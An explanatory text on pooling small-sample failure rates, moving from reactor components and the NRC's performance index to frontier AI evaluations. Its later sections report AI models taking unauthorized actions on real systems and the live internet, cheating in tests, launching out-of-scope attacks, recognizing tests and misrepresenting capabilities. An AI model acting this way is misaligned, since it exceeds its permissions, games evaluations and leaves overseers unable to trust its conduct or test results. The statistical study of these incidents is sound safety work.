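An analyst can check how much a supposed group depends on chance by changing one unit's failure count by one or two and refitting the model. If the group disappears, as the middle group did in the ten-unit example, it is a poor basis for deciding which units are dangerous. A group of several units with long records should remain after this check, and is then worth examining for a physical cause that an engineer could recognize in the next unit before it fails.

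## Reporting rules that limit the damage from pooling

An analyst often cannot tell from short records which population model is right, but can report pooled estimates in ways that do less harm if the chosen model is wrong. The drawback is usually more false alarms about ordinary units.

### Capping how far an estimate can move

A limited translation rule pools as usual but never moves an estimate more than a set distance from the unit's raw estimate. Efron and Morris proposed such rules in 1971 because the usual Bayes estimate has a high expected error when a unit's true value is far from the population mean.

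They worked with normally distributed measurements. Suppose a unit's measured value is X, with standard error σ, and the population has mean m and weight w. Ordinary pooling moves the estimate toward m by w|X − m|. With a cap of d standard errors, the movement is

min(w|X − m|, dσ)

For a normal population, the cost to the group has an exact formula. The share of pooling's gain that the cap gives up is

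2[(1 + c²)(1 − Φ(c)) − cφ(c)], where c = d/√w

and Φ and φ are the standard normal distribution function and density. In return, no unit's expected squared error can exceed 1 + d² times that of its raw value.

| Cap (standard errors) | Gain lost, w = 0.5 | Gain lost, w near 1 | Worst unit's error, relative to no pooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no pooling) | 100% | 100% | 1 |
| 0.5 | 28% | 42% | 1.25 |
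| 1 | 6% | 15% | 2 |
| 2 | 0.1% | 1% | 5 |
| No cap | 0 | 0 | Unlimited |

A cap of one standard error is a good bargain here, since it keeps at least 85% of the gain whatever the population weight.

Failure rates are easier to cap on a log scale, where the standard error of a raw rate is roughly 1/√x. The reported rate then cannot fall below

(x/T) × e^(−d/√x)

For two failures in two years and d = 1, the floor is e^(−0.71), or about 0.49 a year, compared with a pooled estimate of 0.18. After ten failures in ten years, the floor is 0.73 and the pooled estimate is 0.40. The floor depends only on the unit's own record, so a badly chosen population cannot lower it.

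The next table applies this floor to the earlier group of 29 ordinary units and one outlying unit. The cap limits only how far pooling can lower a unit's estimate, so a unit with no failures keeps its pooled estimate.

| Expected squared error | Gamma only | Gamma with cap | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two years: average ordinary unit | 0.0045 | 0.0081 | 0.0072 |
| Two years: outlying unit | 0.67 | 0.41 | 0.55 |
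| Two years: all 30 units | 0.81 | 0.64 | 0.76 |
| Ten years: average ordinary unit | 0.0033 | 0.0037 | 0.0037 |
| Ten years: outlying unit | 0.37 | 0.14 | 0.15 |
| Ten years: all 30 units | 0.47 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The cap does at least as well as the contamination model and does not require the analyst to choose ε or a broad component. If all thirty units were ordinary, though, the cap would raise the group's total error at two years from 0.14 to 0.24, still far below the 1.5 for raw rates.

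The cap increases false alarms. If an operator inspects any unit with a reported rate above 0.3 a year, a two-year-old unit needs five failures to prompt an inspection without the cap but only two with it. The false-alarm rate with the cap is therefore 2.3% per ordinary unit, the same as for the 5% predictive test.

A log-scale cap cannot help when an outlying unit has not yet failed, because the logarithm of zero is undefined.

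Nor does capping one unit's estimate protect the others from its effect on the fitted population. Efron and Morris (1975) give an upper bound on the total expected squared error of Stein's rule, which shrinks each of k measurements toward a guess. With a standard error of 1 for each measurement, the bound is

k − (k − 2)² / (k − 2 + D)

where D is the sum of the squared distances between the true values and the guesses. For 30 units, raw values have a total error of 30. The bound is 2 if every guess is exactly right, but about 24 if a single unit is ten standard errors from its guess. Capping that unit's movement would improve its own estimate without restoring the benefit that the other 29 have lost.

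### Reporting the chance that a rate exceeds a limit

An exceedance probability is the posterior probability that a unit's true rate is above a stated limit. The table uses a limit of 0.5 failures a year. The mixture is again the contamination model with ε = 0.05 and a broad component with shape 0.5 and rate 0.5. The last column uses only the unit's own record, with a standard vague prior.

| Record | Gamma | Mixture | Own record alone |
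|---|---|---|---|
| No failures in two years | 0.02% | 0.3% | 16% |
| One failure in two years | 0.1% | 2.9% | 57% |
| Two failures in two years | 0.5% | 17% | 85% |
| Four failures in four years | 2.0% | 47% | 91% |

For a unit with no failures in two years, changing from the gamma to the mixture barely moves the mean but multiplies the exceedance probability by about 17. Among 300 such units, the expected number above the limit is 0.06 under the gamma and one under the mixture. An analyst who compared only the means would miss this difference.

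A decision that depends on a limit should use the posterior probability that the unit's failure rate exceeds it, because two very different units can have the same posterior mean. One could almost certainly have a rate near 0.3 failures a year, while the other has a 75% chance of being ordinary and a 25% chance of having a rate of one failure a year. If inspection costs C, and leaving a unit above the limit in service costs L, inspection is worthwhile when the exceedance probability is greater than C/L. The threshold is 5% when a missed unit costs 20 times as much as an inspection.

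With the mixture, a 5% threshold triggers an inspection after the second failure in two years, as does the 5% predictive test. Lowering the threshold to 1% triggers one after a single failure, which raises the chance of catching the outlying unit from 59% to 86% but also flags 17% of ordinary units. With the gamma distribution alone, the 5% threshold requires five failures, and the outlying unit has only a 5% chance of reaching that many in two years.

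An exceedance probability therefore cannot correct for a population model whose tail is too light. Like the mixture's pooled estimate, it depends heavily on ε. For two failures in two years, the probability is 4.4% if ε is 1% and 29% if ε is 10%, so an operator with a 5% threshold would inspect the unit only in the second case.

### Printing the unpooled result beside the pooled one

The simplest safeguard is to print each unit's failures, exposure, raw rate and own upper limit next to the pooled results. For a unit with no failures, the one-sided 95% upper limit from its own record is the rate at which a clean record would have a 5% probability:

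e^(−λT) = 0.05, so λ = 3.0/T

After two years without a failure, the record still allows a rate of 1.5 a year.

| Record | Raw rate | Pooled estimate | Pooled 95% upper limit | Own 95% upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No failures in two years | 0 | 0.09 | 0.22 | 1.5 |
| Two failures in two years | 1.0 | 0.18 | 0.35 | 3.1 |
| No failures in ten years | 0 | 0.07 | 0.16 | 0.30 |
| Ten failures in ten years | 1.0 | 0.40 | 0.61 | 1.7 |

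The gap between the two limits shows how much the pooled limit depends on data from other units. In the first row, the unit's own record does not rule out a rate seven times the pooled limit. The pooled limit is a reasonable summary if the units are similar. A reader who doubts that they are can refer to the limit based on the unit's own record.

The unit's own limit holds for any true rate if the failures follow a Poisson distribution. The pooled limit also relies on the population. The outlying unit's true rate is 1 a year, and the pooled limit would reach that rate only if the unit had at least 14 failures in its first two years.

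Better pooled intervals still depend on the assumed population. Morris (2012) reported a method whose intervals had adequate coverage for every individual hospital in a real data set, whatever the hyperparameters, which is a stronger result than good coverage on average across hospitals. But this coverage assumes that each hospital's true value comes from the population, so it is not guaranteed for an outlying hospital.

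The unpooled limit would raise far too many false alarms if it were used to trigger action. With a threshold of 0.5 failures a year, it would flag every unit with less than six years of exposure. Even after six years, an ordinary unit with a rate of 0.1 would have a 45% chance of being flagged, because a single failure would be enough. The unpooled limit is better used to show how little a short record can prove. For example, readers of Hospital Compare could have seen from small hospitals' own limits how little data lay behind an "average" rating.

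### Checking an industry-average rate before using it

Analysts of US nuclear plants often start from published industry-average rates and update them with a plant's own failures. The current rates come from Ma, Wierman and Kvarfordt (2021), *Industry-Average Performance for Components and Initiating Events*, which mostly covers 2006–2020. A later Idaho National Laboratory study of system reliability calls it the most recent update. O'Reilly's *Appendix B Generic Failure Data*, which adapts the rates for a reliability textbook, repeats Ma and colleagues' caution that anyone using the published distributions as priors should check that they are consistent with the plant's data.

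The advice matters more now that the rates are produced differently. Earlier editions sometimes used a deliberately wide distribution, partly to make the results more suitable as priors for a single plant. Ma and colleagues explain that the results are mainly used in the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's own plant risk models, where the wide distributions made the estimated frequency of core damage too uncertain. The newer editions instead use a Jeffreys distribution, which adds half a failure to the industry's total count.

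Suppose the industry has had 20 failures in 200 component-years. The Jeffreys distribution is a gamma with α = 20.5 and β = 200 years, so a plant with two failures in two years would have an estimated rate of 0.11 a year. With a wide gamma that has the same mean but a shape of 0.5, the estimate would be 0.36. The narrower distribution may describe the industry's average rate well, but as a prior for one plant it treats uncertainty about the average as if it were the variation between plants. (Where the records do show variation between plants, the published distributions usually include it.)

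Martz and Picard (1998), in *On comparing PRA results with operating experience*, describe such a check, which uses predictive p-values to compare a plant risk model's results with operating data that the model had not used. Many analysts may skip this step. Huang, Coon and Moore (2024), in *Validation and Adjustment of Prior Distributions to Improve Bayesian Reliability Analysis*, write that Bayesian reliability analysis has traditionally used priors without checking them against the data. They also list double counting among its problems. Industry-average rates can cause double counting because a plant's own failures may already be in the average.

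False alarms add up when many units are tested, so a plant that checked 100 ordinary component types at the 5% level could expect up to five.

### A regulator's index and its backstop

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has combined pooled estimates with a separate limit on failures. Its Mitigating Systems Performance Index estimates how much a safety system's recent reliability and downtime have changed the yearly frequency of core damage. If the increase is above one in a million per year, the system's rating changes from green to white, which brings more regulatory attention. The NRC's *Independent Verification of the Mitigating Systems Performance Index (MSPI) Results* (2005) covers the method and a trial at 20 reactors.

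#### The wide prior

The index uses a "constrained noninformative" prior, which keeps the industry's mean rate but is very wide. For a failure rate, it is a gamma distribution with a shape of 0.5. With the running example's mean of 0.1 a year, β would be 5 years instead of 20, and the estimate for two failures in two years would be 0.36 instead of 0.18. In the thirty-unit comparison at two years, this prior gives a total expected squared error of 0.65, almost the same as the capped estimates, but the average error for ordinary units again rises, from 0.0045 to 0.0066.

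Each calculation covers only the latest 12 quarters and starts again from the same prior, because the NRC regards component reliability as changing over time. Earlier years of good performance therefore cannot hide a recent decline. However, the calculation also never uses more than three years of a persistently bad unit's record, so the outlying unit's estimate would average 0.44 a year indefinitely, less than half its true rate.

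#### Why the index needed a backstop

Even a good estimate of a component's failure rate may barely change the index if the component has little effect on the calculated risk. In the trial, about 11% of systems would have needed more than 20 failures of any one component type to turn white. The NRC considered this undesirable, partly because so many failures could be a sign of a problem that also affects other systems.

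The backstop is a limit on the number of failures in three years among similar components in one system. If the count reaches it, the system turns white whatever the index says. The NRC set two conditions: the probability of a false alarm could be at most 1%, and at most 5% of alarms could be false. The second condition was the stricter one in every case. A straight line gives a close approximation to the resulting limits:

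backstop = 4.65 × expected failures + 4.2, rounded to the nearest whole number

The expected number comes from industry-average rates and the plant's own running hours and demands.

To decide what counted as a false alarm, the NRC divided each of 2,388 plant-level failure estimates by its industry mean. It called a plant's performance degraded if the ratio was above five, which was true of 30 estimates, or 1.3%. All the estimates had already been pooled using empirical Bayes, which may have pulled the ratios of some degraded plants below five. If so, real problems were more common than the NRC assumed, and it could have set the backstop lower while meeting the same conditions.

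The backstop rarely flags ordinary units, but it also misses many real problems. In the running example, a typical unit has 0.3 expected failures in three years, so the formula sets the backstop at six failures. Only about 3 in 100,000 ordinary units would reach it, but the outlying unit would reach it in only 8% of three-year periods. The 5% predictive test would flag a unit at its second failure. It would catch the outlying unit in 80% of three-year periods and flag 4.7% of ordinary units.

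#### What happened in the trial

The service-water pumps at San Onofre 2 in California show what the backstop adds. They failed six times in 2001 and 2002, but good availability offset the failures and kept the index slightly better than its baseline. If each further failure had affected the index as little as these did, it would have taken roughly fifty more to turn it white. The backstop for these pumps was seven failures, so one more would have been enough.

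Even the backstop was slow to respond in this case. The formula gives a limit of seven failures when about 0.6 are expected, so the pumps' six failures were about ten times the industry average. The system stayed green because the backstop treats failure rates up to five times that average as normal, and at that rate six or more failures would occur about 8% of the time.

The NRC later defined a system as "insensitive" if the backstop would always turn it white before the index did. About a third of the 100 systems in the trial were insensitive, or a fifth after the NRC allowed for failures with a shared cause. For those systems, the count of failures is the main protection and the pooled estimate adds little.

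The trial also exposed the opposite problem, because in 17% to 24% of systems a single failure above the expected number could turn the index white. The NRC proposed a "frontstop", which limits the contribution of the most serious failure to half the white threshold. This avoids an alarm based on one unlucky event but can hide a real problem. At Salem 1 in New Jersey, four emergency diesel generator failures in one quarter pushed the index to about three times the white threshold, and the frontstop brought it back to green. The NRC evaluated one of the failures separately and issued a white finding.

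The NRC also considered replacing the wide prior with a mixture. This might have reduced both problems, because the estimate would have changed less after one failure and more after many. The NRC kept the simpler prior, partly because nobody had yet determined the mixture's extra parameters.

#### New reactor designs

The index was built around active mechanical equipment such as pumps, but the AP1000, a newer Westinghouse design, relies on passive safety systems. The NRC's *Mitigating Systems Performance Indicators for New Reactor* (2016), a staff paper, concluded that applying the index to the AP1000 was impractical without changing its scope and formulation. In a 2024 inspection procedure, the NRC says the index is not valid for large new reactors of this type and does not require inspectors to verify it there.

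## Pooling a new frontier AI system with earlier models

New frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their time, pose the same difficulty as a new reactor design, and developers release them every few months. Here the unit is a model, and its exposure is the number of test runs. A failure, or incident, is a run in which the model does something its operators did not authorize. Evaluators often have only ten or so runs of a hard test for each model, partly because a single run can last many hours.

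### A new model with ten test runs

For incidents in a fixed number of runs, the binomial distribution replaces the Poisson and the beta distribution replaces the gamma. A beta(a, b) population has a mean of a/(a + b), and a model with x incidents in n runs has the pooled estimate

(x + a) / (n + a + b)

Suppose the true incident rates of earlier models follow a beta(1, 99) distribution. Their mean is 1%, and 95% of them are below 3%. If a new model has two incidents in ten runs, its raw rate is 20% but its pooled estimate is 3/110, or 2.7%. The pooled estimate gives the population mean a weight of 91%, the same as for the two-year-old unit in the running example.

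A contamination model gives a very different answer. Let 10% of models come from an outlying component in which every rate from 0 to 1 is equally likely. This component gives each possible count in ten runs a probability of 1/11, or 0.091, while the main population gives two incidents a probability of only 0.0071. The probability that the new model is outlying is then

0.1 × 0.091 / (0.9 × 0.0071 + 0.1 × 0.091) = 0.59

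The estimate under the outlying component is 3/12, or 25%, so the pooled estimate is 0.41 × 2.7% + 0.59 × 25% = 16%.

| Incidents in ten runs | Estimate, beta only | Probability of being outlying | Estimate, mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9% | 1.1% | 1.0% |
| 1 | 1.8% | 11% | 3.4% |
| 2 | 2.7% | 59% | 16% |
| 3 | 3.6% | 95% | 32% |

The 10% share of outlying models is a guess, and the estimate is sensitive to it. With two incidents, the mixture estimate is 5% if 1% of models are outlying and 23% if half are. The shape of the outlying component matters less here. Using a beta(1, 4) component, which has a mean of 20%, changes the estimate from 16% to 15%.

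Neither a heavy-tailed nor a mixture population helps much when the new model has had no incidents. A model with a true rate of 20% has an 11% chance of no incidents in ten runs (0.8¹⁰). Both methods then estimate its rate at about 1%, although ten clean runs alone are consistent with a rate as high as 26%. The predictive tail test, with a 5% limit, flags a model at its second incident, so it would flag this model 62% of the time with ten runs and 95% of the time with 22.

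### The case for pooling

Developers train their models in broadly similar ways, so the models may fail for similar reasons. Anthropic found evidence of this when it reviewed four incidents, involving four different Claude models, in which the models had gained unauthorized access to real systems during cybersecurity tests. It identified two recurring problems: the models tended to explain away evidence that the systems were real, and they were willing to risk harm to finish a task. Anthropic had already seen milder forms of both problems in other models, and concluded that the incidents were more severe than earlier ones but not a new kind of failure.

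The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, has published cheating rates that look much like draws from one population. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (July 2026) defines cheating as taking a shortcut to a goal through an action that is out of scope or against the rules. An automated monitor searched records of cybersecurity tests and found cheating attempts by every model, at rates reported in The Decoder.

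| Model | Developer | Test runs with attempted cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | OpenAI | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Anthropic | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic | 7.8% |

GPT-5.4 attempted to cheat in 67 of 475 runs. If the other models also had 475 runs each, which fits all the percentages, chance accounts for about a third of the variance between the observed rates. The true rates would then have a standard deviation of about 2 percentage points around a mean of 11%. A sixth model with two cheating attempts in ten runs would have a pooled estimate of 11.4%, which is probably much closer to its true rate than the observed 20%.

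Estimates from a few runs are noisy. In May 2026 AISI reported that GPT-5.5 had completed one of its simulated attacks in three of ten attempts, and a version of Mythos Preview had completed it in six of ten. The 95% confidence intervals are 7% to 65% and 26% to 88%, so those runs alone are weak evidence of which model is better at the task.

*Don't Pass@k* (2025), a proposal for evaluating language models with Bayesian methods, gives each result a Dirichlet prior, which for yes-or-no results is the beta distribution used above. It supports this kind of borrowing from earlier evidence "when justified". For a new model, borrowing would be justified only if the model is exchangeable with the earlier ones.

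### What an analyst already knows about a new model

Before seeing results, an analyst may have several reasons to doubt that AI models are exchangeable, and these reasons apply more to some kinds of rate than to others.

#### Greater capability

Developers release a new flagship model largely because it can do more than the last one. Evaluators therefore know before running any capability test that the newest model is the most likely to have a higher rate.

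Results from December 2026 show how large the jump between models can be. AISI built a simulated company network, Zero Energy, with strong defences and no deliberately planted route for an attacker. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that ran to completion. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

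If an analyst had used a beta(1, 99) population for success on this test, GPT-6 Astra's 11 successes in 11 runs would have given a pooled estimate of 12/111, or 11%. The 95% lower limit from its own runs alone is 76%. The 11% is clearly too low to report, but the same formula applies when the counts are small enough for the result to look plausible.

*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Help Net Security, 2026) lists the main reservations about the test. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a configuration error by AISI made the test easier than intended by giving the models a better starting position. These conditions limit how far the result applies to real companies. They do less to explain the gap between the Astra models and Sol, unless Sol faced a different setup.

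An analyst can allow for rising capability by letting the population mean follow a trend, much as the revised hospital model let it vary with patient volume. AISI fits such trends to the length of cybersecurity tasks that the most capable models can complete. But AISI reports that recent models exceeded its earlier trends, so a trend can still leave the newest model's estimate too low.

More capable models do not necessarily misbehave more. AISI found no clear relation between a model's capability and how often it tried to cheat, and thought that the details of training, including alignment training (training meant to make a model behave as its developers intend), had a substantial effect. The newest of the three OpenAI models in the table has the middle rate. However, when an incident requires a model both to attempt something and to succeed, its rate can rise through capability alone.

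#### Shared lineage

Models from one developer often share training data and methods, and one may be a modified version of another. Five related models therefore provide less information about the population than five unrelated ones would.

AISI's cheating rates are weak evidence of such an effect. If we again assume 475 runs per model, the combined rate is 12.7% for OpenAI's three models and 8.4% for Anthropic's two. This difference accounts for over 80% of the evidence against a single common rate, and the rates of models from the same developer differ by no more than chance would produce. But with only five models, Anthropic's two would still have the two lowest rates one time in ten if the developer made no difference.

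An analyst who had tested only the OpenAI models would have found no sign of real variation and given all three a rate of 12.7%. Their agreement would have been weak evidence about a model from another company. As with the Farley pumps, the remedy is to give each group its own population or add a term for the developer. With two or three models in a group, however, the analyst can barely estimate the spread within it.

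A low rate for a parent model can also be a misleading guide to its successor. Mythos Preview had the lowest cheating rate of the five, but its successor, Claude Mythos 5, took most of the unsanctioned actions in the July 2026 runs described below. Cheating rates and unsanctioned actions are different measures, so the two results do not directly contradict each other.

#### Changing tests and safeguards

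A failure rate depends on the test conditions as well as the model. AISI often turns off a developer's cyber classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests and actions, to measure what the underlying model can do. Rates from those runs describe a different system from the one the public uses, so an analyst should not pool them with rates from the public system without a term for the safeguards.

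The tests change as well. AISI plans to alter Zero Energy so that future models do not start with the same advantage. A later model's failures on it could therefore reflect a harder test. After its incidents, Anthropic added new tests to its pre-release checks, including a task with no permitted solution. An earlier model could have a clean record because it never faced this task.

The AI system treated as a single unit can also change while keeping the same name. AISI's May 2026 results used a newer version of Mythos Preview than the one it had tested before, and this version solved a simulated attack that no model had previously completed.

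#### Models that recognize a test

A model may behave differently when it detects signs of a test, and more runs do not remove this source of error. Suppose a model has a 20% incident rate when it does not recognize the test and a 1% rate when it does, and that it recognizes the test in 90% of runs. The expected measured rate is then 2.9%. A thousand runs would estimate that figure precisely, but it would still be far below the 20% rate expected in ordinary use. If earlier models recognized fewer tests, their measured rates would not be directly comparable with the new model's.

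The error can go in either direction. In Anthropic's simulated version of one incident, the newer models took harmful actions only after stating that the environment was simulated. Such a model might behave better with real systems than in the test. Anthropic was cautious about how far the results apply to the real world, because its replication was a simulation. A model's statements about its surroundings are also weak evidence, since Mythos 5 repeatedly called its environment a simulation while connected to the real internet.

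OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that observing no failures does not establish that the model is reliable across settings, and that readers should consider the model's awareness of evaluations. Anthropic reports that its pre-release checks did not reveal misalignment as severe as that in its incidents.

### Models that stood apart

#### AISI's July 2026 runs

Claude Mythos 5 is the clearest candidate for an outlying unit among AI models. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs in which seven models tried to solve cybersecurity challenges on two simulated networks. In 10 runs, an agent (a model working on a task on its own) took unsanctioned action on the live internet, directed at real people or organizations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. It found no resulting real-world harm.

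The number of affected runs is a better measure than the number of actions, because one run can contain several actions. Both of Sol's actions came from a single run, so the other nine affected runs were from Mythos 5.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned action | Raw rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% |
| Five other models together | 44 | 0 | 0% |

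Under the invented beta(1, 99) population, Mythos 5 would have a pooled estimate of 7%, a third of its raw rate. Its estimate under the mixture population would be 22%.

Mythos 5 easily fails a leave-one-out test if the runs are independent. Only one of the other six models' 79 runs was affected. Assuming a common rate for those six and a standard vague prior, the chance of Mythos 5 having nine or more affected runs out of 43 is about 1 in 7,000, well below the Bonferroni threshold of 1 in 140 for seven models.

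However, the runs were not independent. AISI says the 19 actions came mainly from one sustained line of activity by one agent. Some later agents also reused what an earlier agent had left behind. If the nine runs amounted to only two independent events, the chance of a result at least that high would be 20%, which is no evidence of an outlier. The test would need at least six independent events to flag Mythos 5.

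The conditions also made such behaviour more likely. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and disabled the cyber classifiers. In some runs, an error in the instructions led the agent to believe the task had no solution within its scope. AISI notes that this does not fully explain the behaviour, since agents sometimes acted the same way when they had what they needed. OpenAI adds that the instructions named some systems as out of scope but did not tell agents how they could use the internet. If the faulty instructions affected more of Mythos 5's runs than other models' runs, they would account for part of the difference.

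The five models with no affected runs averaged only about nine runs each. A model with Mythos 5's 21% rate would have a one-in-eight chance of no affected runs in nine. The data therefore make Mythos 5 look unusual, but they don't show that any particular one of those five models is safe.

#### Anthropic's replication

In tests separate from AISI's July runs, Anthropic later gave several models tasks modelled on its own incidents and those at other companies. In the replication of Mythos 5's incident, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 "seems to be an outlier" on tests of the specific behaviours involved.

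This supports AISI's finding, because it comes from a different set of tests and includes models from the same developer. The size of the gap is less reliable, because Anthropic built the replication around something Mythos 5 had already done, so the test was likely to show that model at its worst. A task based on another model's failure might have produced a smaller gap.

The newer models did better than Mythos 5, so a rule that always treats the latest release as the most dangerous would also have been wrong. But pooling Mythos 5.1 with several safer models could have made its 30% rate hard to see in a short record. Anthropic found the rate concerning, although it was unsure how much the test setup had contributed.

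#### AISI's September 2026 simulation

Before GPT-6 Astra's release, AISI then tested it in a fully simulated setting, again without cyber classifiers. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra completed an attack on software outside the test's scope in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for GPT-5.5.

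The percentages are consistent with 14 attacks in 48 runs for Astra and 3 in 48 for Sol. If those were the counts, the 95% confidence intervals would be about 17% to 44% for Astra and 1% to 17% for Sol. The difference would be unlikely to be due to chance, but its size would be uncertain.

Astra may be the latest point on a rising trend within one developer's models rather than an outlier, and three models are too few to tell which. In either case, a population based on the two earlier models would have a mean near 3%, and shrinkage would pull Astra's estimate in the wrong direction.

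AISI also tried clearer instructions that limited the scope to listed local systems, but Astra still occasionally completed an attack outside that scope. The test was not quite the same for all three models, because only Astra asked for permission. It asked often and received an automatic reply telling it to use its best judgement, which it sometimes took as approval. AISI thought the main limitation was that Astra might have noticed that the environment was simulated.

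#### Conflicting results from OpenAI

OpenAI reports the opposite order from its own tests, in which Astra was significantly less likely than Sol to take misaligned and potentially destructive actions in realistic browsing and workplace settings. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* quotes OpenAI's finding that Sol went beyond the authorized target 48% of the time and Astra 0%. OpenAI also reports that Sol was roughly three times as likely as Astra to misrepresent its own capabilities.

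These results can all be correct, because a model can be safer across a wide range of tasks and still be more dangerous in one unusual situation, just as a pump can be reliable with fresh water and fail often with seawater. Averaging the results into one incident rate would hide the setting in which Astra did worse. An analyst with enough data could give each model an overall rate and a separate adjustment for each type of test, then check the rates and the adjustments for outliers.

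The tester's independence also matters, because OpenAI has a commercial interest in showing that its new model behaves better than the last, while AISI does not sell models. But AISI knew about earlier incidents when it chose its scenario, which evaluators already suspected would cause trouble, so its 29.2% should not be read as Astra's rate in general use.

### Hierarchical models in AI evaluation

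In 2025, AISI introduced HiBayES, a software framework for hierarchical Bayesian modelling of evaluation results. A hierarchical model can pool results across the tasks in a test as well as across AI models. Pooling across tasks is usually safer, because a test may contain dozens of tasks but there are only a handful of comparable models.

How well a "robust" method protects an outlying model still depends on the population distribution. Hierarchical models for success or incident rates often use log-odds, as EXNEX does. The next table shows how much the choice of population distribution matters for two incidents in ten runs. On the log-odds scale, the normal and Student t populations have the same centre as the beta(1, 99), and their scale parameters equal its standard deviation.

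| Population | Estimated incident rate |
|---|---|
| Beta(1, 99) | 2.7% |
| Normal on the log-odds scale | 5.7% |
| Student t on the log-odds scale, 4 degrees of freedom | 10% |
| Beta(1, 99) with a 10% uniform component | 16% |

(The normal and Student t figures are the peaks of the posterior for the log-odds; the others are posterior means.) An analyst who had seen only a few ordinary models could find all four populations reasonable, and the highest estimate is six times the lowest.

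Some evaluation tools avoid the problem by not modelling a population of systems. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) presents evalstats, a frequentist toolkit for small-sample evaluations. The paper acknowledges that one of its recommendations for confidence intervals is evidence for Bayesian methods, and argues that the greater danger in AI evaluation is reporting no uncertainty at all. An interval based only on a new model's runs will be wide, but the good record of older models cannot narrow it.

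*Don't Pass@k* recommends declaring a difference between models only when their intervals do not overlap. With a uniform prior, the 95% intervals for the July runs are about 11% to 35% for Mythos 5 and 1% to 15% for Sol. These overlap, so an analyst following the rule would not declare a difference, even though a standard exact test of the same counts gives a p-value of 0.02. This cautious rule suits ranking models, where reporting a false difference does little good, but it is less suitable for deciding whether to investigate a possible danger.

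Pooling could also end testing too early. AISI's optstop tool continues an evaluation where uncertainty is high and stops it where estimates are precise or stable enough. If an analyst applied such a rule to pooled estimates, the new model's estimate in the example would look quite precise after ten clean runs, with a 95% upper limit of 2.7%. The upper limit from the new model's runs alone would still be 26%, so a stopping rule based on the interval from those runs would keep the test running.

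Quantitative AI risk models combine estimated rates with estimates of exposure and harm, so any error in the rates carries over into the estimated risk. For a new AI model with two incidents in ten runs, the beta population predicts 27 incidents in the next thousand runs under the same conditions, and the mixture predicts 158. If the harm per incident is the same, the estimated risk differs by a factor of almost six. A more capable model may also do more harm per incident, which a count of past incidents does not measure.
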